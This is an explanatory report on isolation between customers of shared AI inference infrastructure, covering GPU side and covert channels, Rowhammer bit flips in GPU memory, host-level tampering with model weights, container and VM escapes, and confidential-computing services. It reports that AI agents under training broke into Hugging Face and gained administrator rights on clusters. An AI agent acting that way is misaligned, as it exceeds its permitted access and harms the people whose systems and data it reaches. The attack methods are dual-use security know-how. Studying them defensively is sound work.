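One experiment tested whether partitions share the counters by running two programs in separate MIG partitions. The first program read one of its pages 254 times, two short of the threshold for moving the page to GPU memory, and paused. The second program then read a number of its own pages, after which the first made its last two reads. The page moved if its counter was still in place. When the second program had read enough pages, the first program's page stayed where it was, because its counter had been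 reassigned to the second program. The results were the same with and without MIG.

The counters can also keep their counts after a process exits. When a program read a page 128 times, exited, restarted and read the same page another 128 times, the page moved because the second run added to the first run's counts. This happened only if another program kept the GPU in use between the runs, since the driver resets the counters when a program starts on an idle GPU. On a busy shared GPU, that reset may not happen for a long time.

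### Sending data through the counters

Two cooperating programs can use the counters as a covert channel. The receiver reads a page almost 256 times and waits. To send a 1, the sender reads enough of its own pages to take over the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing. The receiver then finishes its reads and checks whether the page has moved.

The programs have to use the same set of counters, but neither has access to physical addresses. Nazaraliyev and colleagues solved this with the GH200's 512 MB memory pages. Each page contains 256 regions of 2 MB, which always cover all 256 counters. A program with one such page can therefore reach every set of counters, and there are only eight sets to try.

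With one set, the channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. A second channel used the driver instead. It handles notifications from all partitions in one queue, so a sender can keep it busy and delay the receiver's page. The table also gives an upper limit on the useful rate after error correction, calculated as

$$C = R\,\bigl(1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr),$$

where $R$ is the raw rate and $p$ the error rate. This assumes that the errors are independent flipped bits.

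| Channel | Raw bits per second | Errors | Useful bits per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters, one set | 8,500 | 1.5% | 7,500 |
| Counters, two sets | 15,500 | About 5% | 11,100 |
| Driver delays | 8,100 | 4% | 6,100 |

At 7,500 bits per second, sending a 256-bit key takes 34 milliseconds, and sending 1,000 words of plain text takes about 6 seconds. However, only about half of the attempts to send a message through the driver channel succeeded.

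The sender could be a compromised software library in an engine that has no network access of its own.

### Watching a neighbour through the driver

Without a cooperating sender, an observer learns much less. Nazaraliyev and colleagues ran a spy program in one partition that repeatedly triggered page moves and timed each one. On a quiet system, the spy could make about 20 to 30 more reads before the page moved. When a program in the other partition started work on the GPU or allocated memory, the driver was busier and the delay changed.

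They recorded 20 language models this way, 100 times each for about 48 seconds, and trained a classifier on the recordings. It identified the right model about 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. They then trained a classifier on recordings from CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on a GH200 with a different driver version at Lambda, a commercial provider. Accuracy fell to 72%, still far above chance.

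The models were small, with up to about 3 billion parameters, and the classifier always had to choose from a list of 20 known models. The test between providers relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which would rarely occur on a server that loads its model once and runs for weeks. Starting a new instance for every request protects against leftover data, but it may make this kind of spying easier because each request would produce the burst.

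The spy also estimated how many tokens a request involved, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The victim ran Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on one request at a time. The spy looked for the pattern of delays that marks the end of the work. This pattern appeared later when the model had processed more tokens.

The estimate covers the prompt and reply together, although the paper's abstract calls it the prompt length. The 20 test prompts had only 8 to 18 tokens and the replies had 9 to 128, so most of the variation came from the replies. Generation ran at only about three tokens per second, so an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to roughly 1.5 seconds. If the timing error stayed the same on a model producing 60 tokens per second, the estimate would be off by about 90 tokens. Batching many customers' requests would make the estimate even less accurate, because the accelerator would keep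 working on other requests after one reply ended.

The researchers also used the driver delays to identify which of 25 standard processor benchmarks a neighbour was running, with up to 89% accuracy, even though the neighbour didn't use the GPU. With the counters, they identified ten small GPU programs about 94% of the time, but only after changing those programs to keep their data in main memory. An engine that holds its weights and KV cache in GPU memory would hardly affect the counters.

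### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue. It said that the information is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the connection between the chips.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the attack doesn't require a shared link. The contention arises in the driver and memory management, and they argue that it could also occur between customers on different GH200 modules in the same system. Their finding that software delays outweigh any delay on the link supports this argument.

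NVIDIA's objection that the leaked information is coarse has some merit, and the researchers' reply does not address it. The side-channel experiments revealed what kind of program the victim was running and roughly how much work it did, but not the data it processed. The paper suggests a finer attack in which the spy and the victim own different pages in the same 2 MB region, so that both add to one counter. The spy could then estimate the victim's number of reads to within 5%, but would still not learn what data was read.

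The two sides also disagree about what MIG is for. In these tests, it kept tenants from reading each other's memory, which is enough if that is all a partition has to do. It did not provide noninterference, because one tenant's work affected what another observed.

NVIDIA could close both channels by giving each partition its own counters and its own driver queue. Virtual GPUs would separate the drivers, but NVIDIA doesn't support them on Arm processors such as the GH200's, and the delays might move to the shared manager. Detecting the spy is also difficult. Some published defences rely on finding suspicious patterns in a GPU's performance counters, but MIG gives each partition its own, so a victim can't see the spy's activity there. A provider worried about such leaks can assign all partitions of a chip to the same customer, but this leaves some of them idle.

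### Flipping bits in a neighbour's memory

A *Rowhammer* attack changes information in memory, whereas a side channel only reveals it. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows, and refresh the charges many times a second. If a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip, even if the program has no permission to write to those rows.

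Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in a separate graphics card's memory by repeatedly activating neighbouring rows, an attack known as Rowhammer. They attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out, with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory and error correction switched off. They timed memory accesses to find which addresses lie in neighbouring rows, and used many GPU threads at once to reach about 500,000 activations between refreshes. Eight bits flipped across the four memory banks they attacked.

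One flipped bit can be enough to ruin a model. A weight stored in the common 16-bit format has a sign $s$, an exponent $e$ of five bits and a fraction $m$ of ten bits, and its value is normally

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

The weight 0.5 has $e = 14$, or 01110 in binary. If the first of those bits flips, $e$ becomes 30 and the weight becomes 32,768. In five image recognition models, a single flip of this kind reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%.

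The attack assumes that two customers take turns on the GPU and have data in the same memory bank. The attacker first finds vulnerable rows in their own memory, then gets the system to place the victim's data there. Software can mark shared weights as read-only, but this does not protect them from a fault in the memory chip.

### What error correction prevents

GPUHammer produced so few bit flips that error-correcting code (ECC) memory could repair them, and NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on. ECC is less effective against the attack that *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes.

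Activating a memory row unusually often can corrupt neighbouring rows, so memory chips detect such rows and refresh their neighbours. Attackers therefore also activate decoy rows, so that the chip refreshes the decoys' neighbours instead. Earlier attacks on GPUs activated the decoys about as often as the rows that did the damage. GPUThor activates the damaging rows much more often. This is difficult because a GPU merges repeated reads of the same data into one, so GPUThor spreads the reads over different threads and different parts of the row. It also uses the finding that the defence acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals.

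On an A6000 without error correction, GPUHammer caused 16 bit flips per gigabyte, a later attack called GDDRHammer caused 758, and GPUThor caused 114,488. On an A5000, GPUThor caused 377,552. The error correction stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, and its response depends on how many bits in that group have flipped. At GPUThor's flip rates, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same group, and the error correction fails.

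| Flipped bits in 16 bytes | Response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The GPU repairs the bit | None, apart from an entry in an error count |
| 2 | The GPU detects the error but can't repair it | All programs stop until someone resets the GPU |
| 3 or more | The GPU may "repair" the wrong bit | Programs continue with wrong data |

Across the four GPU models, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips. With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stops every customer's work on that GPU, and recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes. The GPU also replaces the damaged row with one of a limited number of spares. After 512 such errors it reports itself as defective, which would take about three weeks at one error an hour.

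An attacker can also take control of the machine despite error correction. A double bit flip stops the GPU only after about 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker's program can use the altered data. If the flip hits the GPU's address tables, the attacker may gain access to others' memory. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000 to Gain* (2026) reports that the attack gave full administrator rights on the host.

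Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also took over the host, but only with the IOMMU disabled. The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device may access. BIOS settings disable it by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. GPUThor works with the IOMMU on, so enabling the IOMMU isn't a complete solution.

Error correction still makes these attacks much harder because it repairs nearly all the flips. Without it, even the 2025 attack works. But customers can't always turn it on. Lin and colleagues rented three of their four GPU models from a cloud provider that offered no way to do so.

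All of these flips were in GDDR6 memory. The A100, the H100 and other GPUs that serve most large models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks the memory chips. Researchers have flipped bits in an older generation, HBM2, on a laboratory test board at around 20,000 activations, so HBM isn't immune in principle. It is still unknown whether a customer's program could do the same on a current data-centre GPU.

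### Changing a model from the host

In October 2026, CNN's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) described another way to alter a running model. The security company Eclypsium did the work, and NVIDIA took part in the demonstration, as Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains. The method was not a Rowhammer attack, and it didn't start from a neighbouring customer's program.

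In Eclypsium's attack, the attacker controls part of the host machine. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) names the host's operating system and graphics drivers as the easiest targets. From there, the attacker changes the model's weights after the model file has passed the usual checks and the model has loaded. In one demonstration, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that such an attack takes less than a minute. NVIDIA replied that strong protection of memory access blocks it.

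International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026) quotes Eclypsium as saying that the attacker needs a "sufficiently privileged component". Dividing the GPU differently can't protect against an attacker with that much control. The attack matters for isolation between customers mainly if one customer first breaks out of a container or exploits the driver. Every customer who shares the altered weights would then get altered answers.

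### What an observer learns in practice

In experiments, researchers have used side channels between partitions to learn when a neighbour is active, what kind of program it runs, which model it uses, and roughly how many tokens that model processes. They did not recover the text of a prompt in any of these experiments. The *LeftoverLocals* attack did recover a chatbot's replies, but from uncleared memory rather than through a side channel.

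Coarse information can still be sensitive. Some services send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, so the choice of model reveals whether the service judged a question easy or hard. If a hospital runs a model trained to read scans, the model's activity shows when patients come in. If an application answers with either "no" or a detailed explanation, the length alone reveals which answer it gave.

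Rowhammer attacks are more dangerous in this respect. Flipping a bit doesn't reveal a prompt by itself, but an attacker who uses the flips to take over the host can read any text that passes through its main memory. Partly for this reason, the side-channel results should not be treated as an upper limit on what a malicious neighbour might learn.

Encrypting a customer's workload doesn't remove timing effects. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists side channels and physical attacks among the threats that its confidential computing does not cover.

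### TPUs and AMD accelerators

There is little published evidence on whether customers can spy on each other through Google's TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) or AMD's data-centre accelerators. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite no work with either kind of chip in its title. The best-known result for AMD, *LeftoverLocals*, did not test the kind of contention that PAGE404 exploits.

This lack of evidence is probably due more to researchers' limited access than to the chips themselves. NVIDIA's GPUs are easy to buy or rent, and many researchers know how to program them. PAGE404 also depended on NVIDIA's open-source driver, which the researchers modified to find out how the counters work. TPUs are available mainly through Google's own cloud, where an outsider can't change the host's driver. The general causes of these leaks, such as shared memory, limited tables and a common driver, are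 not specific to NVIDIA. A provider that divides a non-NVIDIA accelerator between customers would have to test it, because the lack of papers doesn't show that the chip is safe.

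## Containers, drivers and virtual machines around the accelerator

A customer with a dedicated accelerator still shares software with other customers on the same machine. A program that breaks through that software may reach the other customers' accelerators and disks, and any prompts in main memory.

### What each boundary leaves shared

A *container* is a group of processes with its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs. The kernel, the core of the operating system, creates this view. All containers on a machine share the same kernel, so one kernel bug can expose them all to attack.

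Containers also share the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of recently used files in main memory. On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let an ordinary program change those copies. *copy.fail* describes how an attacker could use the flaw to escape from a container run by Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. Daytona (2026), which rents out environments for running code, paused new sign-ups until it had patched all its machines, so that nobody could open an account just to exploit the flaw. Arges, Zaman and Islam report in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability* that the flaw put no Cloudflare customer data at risk.

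A *user-space kernel* adds a layer between the customer's program and the host's kernel. Google's gVisor, the best known, is an ordinary program that handles most requests for files, memory and network connections itself. It makes far fewer kinds of calls to the host's kernel than the customer's program could, so an attacker usually has to break gVisor first. daily.dev's *We Built a Private-Document AI App to Test Platform Security* reports that Modal uses gVisor, and rates Modal's isolation of running code the strongest among six inference platforms.

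A *small virtual machine*, or microVM, runs its own kernel on hardware simulated by software called a hypervisor. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) describes how the hosting company Vercel uses a program called Firecracker to run customers' code in a container inside a microVM. An attacker who escapes the container is still inside a virtual machine that belongs to the same customer.

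| Boundary | Separate for each customer | Shared with neighbours | Usual route to a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | View of files, network and processes | Host's kernel, page cache and GPU driver | The host's driver |
| gVisor | The same, plus a kernel for most calls | Host's kernel through fewer calls, GPU driver | gVisor passes calls to the host's driver |
| Small virtual machine | Kernel, and the GPU driver if it has a whole GPU | Hypervisor, host's network and disk code | The host assigns it a GPU |
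| Whole machine | Everything inside | Network, and firmware that earlier customers may have changed | Its own driver |

### Why a GPU complicates the boundary

GPU drivers are large, and part of the driver runs inside the kernel. All containers on a machine send their GPU calls to the same driver, so a flaw there can let one customer into the host, however well the GPU itself keeps customers apart. Red Hat also points out that if one customer needs driver version 560 and another needs 550, containers on the same host can't satisfy both.

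gVisor helps less with the driver than with the rest of the kernel. It can reject GPU calls it doesn't recognise, but it has to pass the others to the host's driver. Once a program has set up its access, it also sends most of its work to the GPU through shared memory, where gVisor can't inspect each job.

A GPU can read and write main memory without going through the processor, which is called *direct memory access*. The processor's usual memory protection doesn't apply to these accesses. When a host assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine, the hypervisor therefore uses the IOMMU to limit the GPU to that machine's memory. The driver runs inside the virtual machine, so a customer who breaks it affects only their own copy.

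If a provider splits a server's eight GPUs evenly between two customers, by default all eight may still be able to exchange data over the fast links between them. Red Hat recommends dividing the links to match the GPU groups, and configuring the scheduler so that it never combines GPUs from different groups in one assignment.

### Cleaning a device for the next customer

A GPU has its own memory, registers and firmware (the built-in software that controls it). When a virtual machine ends, the host can reset the GPU, which stops its work and returns the registers to their starting values. The provider also has to make sure that no data remains in GPU memory. Overwriting all 141 GB on an H200 takes about 29 milliseconds at peak bandwidth. Firmware is harder to clean because it survives a reset and a power cut.

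The network card can be a bigger problem than the GPU. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, discusses NVIDIA's BlueField cards, which many providers use to keep customers' network traffic apart. Each card is a small computer with its own processor and operating system, so reinstalling the host's operating system doesn't reinstall the card's. A customer who alters the card's software could therefore leave the change in place for the next customer.

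By default, a BlueField card trusts the host's administrator, and a customer who rents a whole machine is usually the administrator. Nanos and colleagues found that on at least one host, the customer had access to the private link between the host and the card. NVIDIA offers a mode that closes this link, and the report recommends reinstalling the card's software and firmware between customers. Reinstalling is reasonable for machines rented by the week but far too slow between requests.

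### Customers who send text and customers who send code

Most of the failures below require the attacker to run a program on the provider's machine. A customer who can only send prompts can't normally do that, because the engine treats a prompt as data. They would first have to find a flaw in the engine or gateway, like the SGLang flaw that the intruder at NEAR AI exploited. Text-only services can still leak without any uploaded code, as with the 155 replies at Cloudflare that contained other customers' text.

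Many AI services accept code from customers, who may upload a container or a model in a format that can include instructions. Loading a file in Python's pickle format, long the usual way to store models, runs any such instructions in it. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of them. Customers who send only text can also run programs if the service lets its model execute code, though the service can run that code on machines that have no accelerators and hold no other customers' prompts.

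Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* refers to earlier work in which the security company gained access to customer data through uploads. In 2024, its researchers uploaded a malicious pickle model to Hugging Face, which runs models for customers. Loading the model ran their code, and they obtained credentials for the cluster that could have given them access to other customers' models. On Replicate, a similar service, they uploaded a container and found that it shared a network connection with the queue of customers' requests. They could have read other customers' prompts and changed the results. Both companies fixed the problems before Wiz published its findings.

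In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into Hugging Face. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents uploaded datasets with malicious description files, which made Hugging Face's servers reveal credentials and then run the agents' code. About 13 hours later, the agents had administrator rights on several Kubernetes clusters. One weakness was that Hugging Face had no rule to reject high-privilege containers.

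### Escapes through NVIDIA's container software

A container has no access to a GPU until other software provides it. On most NVIDIA machines, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit does this by making the GPU and the driver's files available as the container starts. Part of the toolkit runs with full administrator rights on the host while handling a container image that may come from a stranger.

In 2024, Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. *NVIDIAScape: Breaking Container Isolation with CVE-2025-23266* classes it as a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The toolkit checked a file and used it slightly later, so a malicious image could substitute something else in between and let an attacker take over the whole host. NVIDIA's first fix, in version 1.16.2, was incomplete, so the company issued a second in early 2025.

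The next flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was much easier to exploit. One of the toolkit's start-up programs used settings from the container image, including one that makes Linux load an extra library, and looked for files inside the image. With three lines of build instructions, an attacker could therefore create an image containing a malicious library that the host would run with full rights.

Every version up to 1.17.7 had the flaw. Wiz considered the danger greatest in AI services where customers run their own containers on shared machines, because one customer could steal or alter the data and models of all the others. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. NVIDIA announced it on 15 July along with version 1.17.8, which keeps the image's settings away from the privileged program. On 18 July, the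 US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation in MITRE's record of the flaw.

A year later, several GPU clouds had still not installed the fix. Nanos and colleagues ran a harmless test of the flaw on them and obtained administrator rights outside the container. The containers on those clouds ran inside virtual machines, which the researchers did not try to escape. The virtual machines thus served as a second, different kind of boundary and limited the damage from a flaw the providers should have fixed long before. Wiz likewise advises providers never to rely on containers alone.

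### A flaw outside the hypervisor

Virtual machines can also fail to isolate workloads. In August 2026, Vercel offered up to $50,000 per bug to anyone who could break its isolation. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* describes a flaw in Linux's network packet handling code that the security company pwn.ai found within three days, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The host runs this code on behalf of every virtual machine.

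Linux can postpone calculating a packet's checksum and record where to write the result. A virtual machine could supply a location inside the packet's header, so the host would check the header and then overwrite part of it with the checksum. Later code relied on the altered header, and some of the host's memory leaked to the virtual machine. The fix makes Linux confirm that the checksum begins after the header before writing anything.

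The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers read host memory from Vercel's live sandboxes but ran code on the host only in laboratory tests. In November, Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* showed how to use the flaw to gain full administrator rights on a host running Firecracker.

Vercel counted only one critical finding in the contest, which suggests that this kind of boundary is hard to break. But the boundary also depends on the network and disk code that the host runs for its virtual machines, where a mistake can be as serious as one in the hypervisor. None of this depended on a GPU, and adding one would give the attacker more code to examine.

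### Leftover disk data at Cloudflare

A fault that Cloudflare disclosed on 24 September 2026 let a paying customer read data that other customers' deleted containers had left on the same server, without a container escape (The Hacker News, *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk*, 2026). It affected Cloudflare Containers and Cloudflare Sandboxes, which the company sells as a safe place to run untrusted code, including code written by AI agents.

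Cloudflare's servers allocated disk space in blocks of 64 KB. When a customer deleted a container, its blocks went back into a pool shared by all accounts. Linux normally wipes a block before giving it to a new container, but Cloudflare had turned this off. Researchers from the security company Accomplish wrote 4 KB into a newly allocated block and then read the whole block. The other 60 KB still held a previous container's data.

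The researchers found leftover data in 18 of 24 attempts on servers that Cloudflare chose, and on 20 of 22 underlying machines across four continents. The blocks contained complete databases, browser profiles and files with credentials. An attacker could not choose whose data came back, and they did not show any way to alter live data.

Accomplish reported the fault on 4 September. Cloudflare first turned wiping back on, and by 14 September the researchers had confirmed that their method no longer worked. But old data remained in blocks that running containers already had, and in stored copies of container images that new containers could inherit, so Cloudflare had to replace every running disk and clear those copies. It finished on 19 September. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse in its records, but it did not say how far back they go or when it had turned wiping off.

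The same kind of mistake had occurred before in the cloud software OpenStack. Launchpad's *ScaleIO (thin) volumes contain previous data (follow-up to 1699573)* records that new disks could contain data from deleted ones. The first fix there also covered only some of the affected disks.

### SemiAnalysis's test of 25 GPU clouds

Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Nanos and colleagues worked from a customer's position. They checked software versions against published security warnings, looked for configuration mistakes and built working demonstrations of some known flaws. They did not look for new flaws, so their results show how well providers apply existing fixes.

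Some of the mistakes exposed only information about other tenants. GPU servers often communicate over InfiniBand, a fast network on which keys determine which machines can see each other. One provider had created a new key but left the default one active, and the researchers could list 532 machines and endpoints, including other customers'. At another provider, the monitoring page hid other tenants' data, but the access token it used could read every tenant's. The exposed records included inference engines' request counts and times to first token, so another tenant could have directly read some of what a side channel would only let it infer. The tenants included banks and a national intelligence agency.

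In the most serious case, a provider ran different customers' containers on the same machines under a single Kubernetes system. Its software was more than two years out of date, its network rules did not keep tenants apart, and the program that controls each machine was reachable from the internet. Nanos and colleagues built an attack in an afternoon and ran code in another tenant's environment, which was a second account of their own. The provider used the open-source software vCluster to separate customers. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) says the provider ignored vCluster's recommendations by sharing machines. The company has an interest in that explanation, but Nanos and colleagues agree with it.

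One of the other tenants on that system was a well-known inference provider, which sold access to open models through OpenRouter. Its customers could send only text, but the company rented machines where other tenants could run code. An attacker could have read the customers' prompts and perhaps changed the replies. If a developer's AI agent carried out a command in an altered reply, the attacker would also have reached the developer's computer.

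The report names none of the providers where its researchers crossed from one tenant to another. This gave the providers time to fix the problems without attracting attackers, and each one either confirmed a fix in writing or let SemiAnalysis verify it. However, customers can't find out whether their provider was among them, and other researchers can't check the findings. Nanos and colleagues also don't say how many of the 25 had each problem, so the "most" in their title is hard to assess. They list escapes from virtual machines among their results but describe only escapes from containers in detail. SemiAnalysis has published a free program that checks a rented cluster for outdated software, but people who only buy access to a model can't run it because they have no access to the machine.

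## Private inference services that promise to keep nothing

Containers and virtual machines isolate customers from each other, but not from the company that runs the host. *OpenPcc* (2026) points out that if a provider rents its virtual machines, the cloud company can examine their memory too. Apple, Google and Meta each run an AI service meant to prevent such access. A phone sends private messages, emails or recordings to a large model in a data centre, and the company promises that not even its own staff can read them and that nothing remains afterwards.

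### Keeping the operator out

A trusted execution environment on a server is usually a *confidential virtual machine*. The hypervisor starts it and gives it memory and processor time, but can't read its contents. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains how this works on AMD processors. A small security processor inside the chip creates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine and passes it to the memory controllers without revealing it to the host. Data is readable inside the chip but encrypted in main memory. The encryption also depends on the physical address, so the host can't usefully move an encrypted block to another address. Further checks stop the hypervisor from restoring old pages or remapping current ones, though it can still prevent the machine from running.

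The GPU needs its own protection. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's H100 blocks outside access, including through debugging connections and performance counters, but does not encrypt its memory. The driver encrypts everything that travels between the GPU and the virtual machine. Meta acknowledges that someone with physical access might tap the GPU's memory or read it after cutting the power, although the memory's position inside the chip package makes this difficult. When a model needs several H100s, the fast links between them carry data unencrypted. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the links between them.

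### How a phone checks the server

Encryption helps only if the phone knows which software holds the key. Attestation provides that information. In Meta's service, it works like this:

1. The phone sends the server a random number, called a nonce.
2. The confidential virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and gathers evidence about the software it has loaded.
3. The security processor signs a report with a secret key unique to that chip.
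4. The phone traces the signature back to an AMD key built into the app. It also checks that a log kept by Cloudflare lists the software and that Meta has not revoked it.
5. The phone sends its request, encrypted so that only that virtual machine can read it.

In simplified form, the signed report is

$$\text{Sign}_k\bigl(m,\ H(p),\ H(e, n)\bigr),$$

where $k$ is the chip's secret key, $m$ a fingerprint of the software loaded at start-up, $p$ the virtual machine's new public key, $e$ the other evidence and $n$ the nonce. Without $m$, Meta could run altered software unnoticed. Without $p$, it could pass on a genuine report but substitute its own public key and read the traffic. Without $n$, anyone who had stolen a virtual machine's private key could keep presenting an old report from a different computer.

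Trail of Bits' security review *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) found that Meta's attestation lacked this last kind of protection and rated the problem high severity. Phones now check the nonce on every connection.

### Two users inside one protected machine

None of this separates two users whose requests run in the same engine. The processor encrypts the whole virtual machine with one key, however many users' prompts it holds. Meta states that each of its confidential virtual machines serves multiple users, and that an attacker who compromises any service inside one could reach other users' messages.

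The GLM-5.3 fault at Cloudflare could have happened the same way inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware would have encrypted the memory, and attestation would have confirmed that the server was running the published version of SGLang, which contained the bug. Investigators would have known from the attestation exactly which version to examine, but it would not have kept anyone's text out of the 155 replies.

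Separation between users therefore depends on how each service handles requests inside the protected area.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips, and the whole server is the protected environment. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company left out remote shells and general-purpose logging, so administrators have no tool for reading a request. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and phones send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

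Apple's inference process deletes a request's data after finishing the request. Apple also periodically recycles the address spaces that handle user data, in case any unexpectedly remains in memory. When the server reboots, its security chip creates new random keys for the data volume and does not keep the old ones, so everything previously written there becomes unreadable.

Deleting data after a reply works only if the software finds every copy. Replacing the disk keys doesn't require finding the copies, but it happens only at a reboot, so it doesn't separate requests handled between reboots. Recycling address spaces, like regularly restarting the inference engine, only limits how long a mistake can last.

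Apple also tries to stop an attacker from singling out a person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and the load balancer receives no information about who is asking. The phone encrypts each request so that only a few servers can decrypt it. If it chose 20 servers out of 2,000, for example, one compromised server could decrypt about 1% of requests, and the attacker could not choose whose.

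Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and used it to send their own requests. They found that replies did not depend on a user's earlier requests. This is consistent with Apple deleting the data, but it is weak evidence because a server could store requests without using them in later answers. Dittmar and colleagues stress that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data. Researchers can inspect the programs Apple publishes but can't rebuild them from source code to check that the two match.

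The experiments also showed problems with the tokens that let a device use the service anonymously. Apple's one-time tokens worked two to five times. Each also contains a value that links it to a longer-lived token for that user and device. The server processing a request receives both tokens, so a compromised server could work out which requests came from the same device, though not directly whose device it was.

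Some of Apple's newer features keep data for longer than one request. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) notes that Apple expanded the front page of its PCC Security Guide on 7 July 2026. The chapters it lists include "Multi-Turn Agent", a feature that handles conversations over a persistent connection with "bounded cross-request state". For that feature, the boundary is closer to a session than to a single request.

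### Apple's software in Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple announced that some Private Cloud Compute requests would run on Google Cloud. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists the hardware as Intel processors that support confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software may run.

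This system gives each request its own process only at the edge, before the request reaches the shared inference software. The process runs in a separate namespace, which limits what it can access on the machine. A process per request is most useful at the edge because code that parses untrusted input is a common target for attackers and doesn't need a GPU. An attacker who takes over the process should find no one else's request there.

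An attacker who takes over the inference software could access other users' text. Apple limits this risk by recycling the shared software after a "short time-to-live", but doesn't specify the length in its announcement. At two requests per second, a process handles 7,200 requests if it runs for an hour and 120 if it runs for a minute. Recycling doesn't protect users whose requests are running at the same time.

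Apple keeps a server's identity keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. An intruder who breaks into the inference software should therefore be unable to copy the keys and impersonate the server after the software restarts.

Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview and update the Security Guide later in the year. No chapter title in the July list mentions Google Cloud. The guide changed again on 14 August, and ConductAtlas classed the change as low severity.

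### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's service runs the servers that receive and direct requests in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, but it runs its models on TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a hardened platform for these chips that allows no shell access and provides protection the company calls comparable to that of a typical trusted execution environment. Google discards a user's data at the end of the session. It uses virtual machines to stop a compromised service from affecting others, which is different from giving each user a virtual machine.

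Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that each new prompt requires a new session and that Google's phones don't check the server's hardware report. The phone encrypts its request with a public key it already knows, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore uses that key only for servers approved by Borg Prime, the system that manages programs across Google's network.

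Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects well against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data. They consider this unavoidable, since whoever designs the chips could always add a way to extract data. Computing directly on encrypted data would avoid the problem, but it is far too slow for modern models.

Even if a company always has this power, it matters whether outsiders would notice the company using it. At the time of the review, Google published only fingerprints of its programs, which can confirm that two files are identical but don't reveal what a file does. Auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to check what the programs did. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

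### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp uses Meta's service for features such as summarising unread messages. The models run in vLLM on H100 GPUs. Meta turns off the persistent KV cache, so cached text lasts only as long as its request. This prevents the timing leak that shared prefix caches create, but the phone has to resend the conversation each time and the service has to process it again. Turning off the cache doesn't necessarily wipe old keys and values from memory.

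Meta also regularly restarts the virtual machines and lets only approved kinds of log entries leave them. It hides the amount of traffic between the main server and the models that classify messages, because a difference in size could reveal a classification. Web search is an exception to the service's secrecy. If the user has left it on, a model can send up to five queries of 100 characters each, in plain text, to Meta's ordinary systems and on to a search engine.

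Researchers whom Meta considers eligible can obtain the programs, but the models and system prompts stay private, and only their fingerprints appear in Cloudflare's log. The log is a simple list rather than the tree of linked hashes that many transparency logs use, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

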